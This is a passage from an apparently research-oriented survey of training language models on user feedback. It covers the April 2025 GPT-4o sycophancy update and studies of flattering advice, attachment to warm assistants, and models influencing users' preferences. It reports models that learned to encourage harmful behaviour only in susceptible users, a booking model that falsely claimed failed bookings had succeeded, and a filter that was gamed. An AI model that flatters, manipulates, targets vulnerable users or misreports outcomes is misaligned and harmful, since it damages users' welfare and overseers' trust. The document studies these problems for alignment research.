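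Recent evidence on KTO itself comes from benchmarks. *Bathys* (2026) trained search agents with KTO and DPO and tested them on 200 questions that require finding obscure information online. KTO scored 57.0% against DPO's 49.5% with a 9B model, and 66.5% against 63.5% with a 27B model. With so few questions, both gaps could be due to chance.

A company with a large product could run the missing comparison between KTO and Binary Classifier Optimization. Live reactions are already binary, so the company could train the same starting model with each method on the same log. Reliably detecting a 5% difference in the rate of heart reactions would require more than six million messages per version, or somewhat more to allow for people who react repeatedly. The company would also have to measure outcomes that neither version was trained on, because one version might earn more hearts just by saying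 goodbye more often.

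## Whether what users approve of is good for them

When a new model gets more hearts or thumbs up, we learn only that people liked its answers when they read them. A human-aware objective could aim for that approval, or for something that matters more to the user. Suppose someone with a sprained ankle asks whether to run a race on Saturday. The assistant replies that they know their body best and should go for it.

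| Possible aim | What it means | Does the answer succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary approval | The user likes the answer on reading it | Yes, it gets a thumbs up |
| Considered approval | The user would still endorse it after hearing the relevant facts | No, they would change their mind if a doctor explained the risk |
| Later satisfaction | The user is glad of the answer once they know how things turned out | Yes, they finish the race and remember it fondly |
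| Welfare | The answer makes the user's life go better, whether or not they notice | No, the ankle gives way for years, which they put down to bad luck |

Considered approval and welfare can also diverge, since a runner who knows the risk may still choose the race.

Nearly all the feedback discussed so far measures momentary approval. Measuring people's value curves more accurately would not change this, because those curves describe how good an outcome feels. A loss fitted perfectly to this runner would only predict the thumbs up more reliably.

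### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed this on too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a more detailed explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

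OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point less than an honest one on the primary signal and two points more on the thumbs signal. The honest answer wins by 0.4 if the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, but the flattering one wins by 0.2 if they are 0.6 and 0.4. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so how much the thumbs signal contributed remains unknown.

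OpenAI's update had done well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live test liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user signals, and later called this the wrong decision. The live test was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which can favour a model that has learned to please users.

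By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when the metrics are good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try new versions early. In its first post, OpenAI had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but this would still reward the advice to the runner, because the runner never regrets the race.

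### Sycophantic advice about quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how flattery affects people who ask for advice. They first gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts about quarrels in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in such a quarrel and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a supportive or critical chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how the supportive version changed people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with the critical one.

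| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's stated source | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the supportive replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they were 13% more inclined to use the same model again. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

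The comparison does not show whether the differences came from flattery, condemnation or both. According to the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, and they report that people often took neutral replies as support. In the live chats, nobody established who was in the wrong, and the experiment measured intentions straight afterwards, not whether anyone apologised.

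*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak tendency to favour flattery in preference datasets. This tendency was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. In Community Alignment, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The datasets differed most on unjustified claims about morals and relationships, where Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points and Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured it.

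Training can magnify a weak preference. If the labels for a single question split 28.4 to 19.8, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of the agreeable answer by $(28.4/19.8)^{10}$, or about 37. The Community Alignment split would multiply them by only 2.7. Answers differ in many other ways, so these figures do not predict how a whole model would change, but they suggest the choice of dataset matters.

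### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking assistant

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after the first conversation. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to five versions of an assistant and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions differed in warmth, which the researchers adjusted by adding or subtracting a direction in the internal activations of a 70B Llama model. The coldest version was formal, and the warmest acted like a friend with feelings and experiences of its own.

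| Outcome | Difference between the warm and cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful it was, whole month | +0.2 points, not significant |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 standard deviations |
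| Social health after the month | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

First-session ratings, which resemble most training data, overstated how much people would enjoy the warm versions later. People's wish to continue also outlasted their enjoyment, which Kirk and colleagues call a gap between wanting and liking. They found this gap in 23% of participants, and estimate that one additional person would develop it for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one.

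A company that rewards return visits, or reactions that correlate with them such as Meta's hearts, may train for wanting, which is not one of the four aims in the first table. The moderately warm version created the most attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was more than halfway from neutral to that level of warmth.

Emotional health did not differ, so the trial does not show that warmth harms the average user. Much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so some of it may be an ordinary reaction to that loss.

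### Learning to target susceptible users

A model can behave well on average and still seriously harm a few users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8B Llama model with repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds when every user rewarded encouragement. When only 2% did, it learned to encourage those users and still gave the others sound advice.

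Even such a small group can raise a model's approval rate, because the model can respond to each user differently. Suppose the susceptible 2% give a thumbs up to harmful encouragement 90% of the time and to honest advice 30% of the time, while for everyone else the rates are 10% and 80%. Giving everyone harmful encouragement would earn approval in 11.6% of conversations, and giving everyone honest advice would earn it in 79.0%. Giving harmful encouragement only to the susceptible users and honest advice to the rest would earn it in 80.2%. A company whose model shifted from honest advice for everyone to this mix would see approval rise by 1.2 percentage points and might take this for a small improvement.

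The 2% model scored about the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data to the training set did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful examples often helped, but it backfired in a travel-booking setting. The unfiltered model had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and the filtered one learned to talk users out of booking.

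Williams and colleagues simulated the users and deliberately made some of them reward harmful behaviour. The experiment therefore shows what training on such feedback can do, but it does not measure how many real users give it.

Personalisation could make it easier for a model to target susceptible users. Williams and colleagues' model had to identify them from hints about their character, whereas a user embedding learned from someone's past ratings could encode the same information directly. A model trained separately for one person would also lack other people's feedback to restrain it, as P-DPO did when it wrote empty summaries. An auditor might never see the harmful behaviour unless they tested the right user profile.

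Newer tests have examined the effect of putting a user's profile in the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models questions from invented users, designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. Placing that user's profile directly before the question raised the rate of such agreement by 7.0 percentage points. A conversation with a different invented user also raised it, while long impersonal text lowered it slightly. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement, though not in Llama 4 Scout. *OP-Bench* (2026) adds tests of whether a model with a memory accepts false facts, confirms invented memories or always takes the user's side.

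None of these tests involved training a model on users' feedback. They show that a profile can increase agreement, but not that current models would learn to single out susceptible people. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, giving the assistant a memory of earlier conversations mostly had no effect on the participants.

### When the model changes the user

So far, the user's preferences have been the fixed target and the question has been whether feedback measures them well. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, question whether the target is fixed at all. Their argument has four steps:

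1. A training objective usually scores behaviour with a single reward function, as if a person's preferences never changed.
2. People's preferences do change, partly because of the AI systems they use.
3. Feedback given after such a change reflects the new preferences.
4. Training favours whatever behaviour earns the most total reward, including behaviour that makes people easier to please.

A model can therefore score better by changing the user, without any instruction to do so. If $h_t$ is the person's state of mind at time $t$, the total reward as they experience it is

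$$\sum_t R_{h_t}(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ the model's action. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so the first one earns −100. But it turns him into a believer, and every later one earns +100. Over three or more steps, the best policy is to convert him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him here, but it would lock in the views of someone who was already a believer and might have changed their mind. Scoring by his final preferences strengthens the model's incentive to convert him even further. Looking only one step ahead rules out slow persuasion but not clickbait, which is rewarded immediately and reduces trust later. A stricter rule allows only policies that every version of the person would prefer to having no AI system, but in Bob's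 case the only policy that passes is doing nothing.

The third and fourth steps are weaker for the methods in common use. KTO and DPO score one answer at a time and do not reward a model for what a user will like next month. A live product can still drift in this direction, because each round of training uses feedback from people whom earlier versions have influenced. Kirk and colleagues' results support the second step, since people's intention to seek AI companionship increased after a month with a warm assistant but not after a single session. But *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that existing studies do not establish a complete loop in which sycophancy, manipulation and loss of privacy feed one another. It adds that persuasion is not always manipulation, because people can benefit from changing their views for good reasons.

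A human-aware loss could also reward a system for lowering users' expectations, if its reference point tracked each user's real expectations over many conversations. After a week of poor answers, a decent one would feel excellent and earn a larger gain. KTO avoids this because its reference point does not depend on what users expect. A loss built on measured personal reference points would need some other protection.

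Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that a model's influence could also make preferences more alike across a population. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers, everyone gets them, and in each round a tenth of the others come to prefer them. The majority grows to 64%, then to about 68%. The company would see approval rise although the answers had not improved. Personalisation would reduce this pressure, but it could entrench each person's existing tastes.

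### Feedback after the outcome and other remedies

Asking for feedback after the consequences are known would catch answers that please people by misleading them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compare two ways of valuing advice:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(s|z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P(s)}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

Here $s$ stands for the facts, $z$ for the user's state of mind after the conversation, and $U$ for how well things turn out. In the first formula, the facts come from the user's beliefs $b$, which the assistant can distort. In the second, they come from a simulation $P$ that doesn't depend on what the assistant said.

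Liang and colleagues tested this with a simulated shop assistant. A purchase that met the customer's requirement at the lowest price was worth 1, no purchase 0, and a purchase that failed the requirement −1. If the customer wants 8K resolution and no television in the shop has it, honest advice leads to no purchase and a value of 0. If the assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K and the customer is 90% confident that this is true, the customer expects a value of 0.8 from buying it, but the true value is −1. When they trained a 7B Llama model on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while the true value fell below zero. When the simulated customers saw the outcome before giving feedback, both satisfaction and true value rose. They also report better results in a study with people.

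Hindsight works best when the outcome arrives soon and is easy to check. It would not help the runner, who never connects the weak ankle with the race, or Bob, who would approve of his own conversion.

Long-run measures of wellbeing come closer to measuring welfare, but effects on them are small and slow to appear. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 6,300 people per group, or fewer with an adjustment for earlier scores. A large company could run a study that large, but it still could not tell which of hundreds of answers had made the difference, so such measures are more useful for deciding whether to release a model than as a training reward.

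A separate penalty for sycophancy can act on single answers, but it should apply only when the user's claim calls for correction. Otherwise the model will learn to contradict people who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' automatic grader makes this distinction and agreed with human judgements in about 92% of cases. A model could learn to exploit the remaining errors, as the travel-booking model exploited its filter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also picked values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. Training a small model with judge instructions that emphasised these values produced 3.0 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training with instructions that played them down.

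Users could also control their own profiles. Since a profile placed just before the question had the largest effect, a button to answer without it might help someone who wants an independent opinion. Developers could also let the profile affect an answer's length and difficulty but not its verdict. They could check this by asking the same question with different profiles and comparing the conclusions. Control alone has limits, because some people will choose flattery and others may give up on the settings. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who felt that customising the assistant made it less intelligent.

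### Who decides what is good for the user

A developer who penalises an answer that a user liked overrules that user. Adults may want encouragement more than criticism, and a company has no special knowledge of how they should live. Its idea of welfare may also reflect its own interests or one culture's norms. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the Reddit verdicts they used may reflect that community's biases.

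One reply is that leaving everything to thumbs up is not neutral either, because OpenAI had to choose how much weight to give them, and any weight favours some kinds of answer. Another is that the assistant can correct a false belief without taking a decision away from anyone. It can explain the risk to the ankle and let the runner decide. In a quarrel, the other person's interests also count.

These replies are convincing for false claims and hidden risks but much weaker for matters of value. A developer could justify almost anything by asserting that users would approve if they thought about it properly. Users' considered approval is a useful standard only if someone asks them for it. A company could invite a random sample of users to read the best case against the advice they received and then rate the advice again. If most runners still wanted the encouragement after reading about the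 risk, the developer would have little reason to withhold it.
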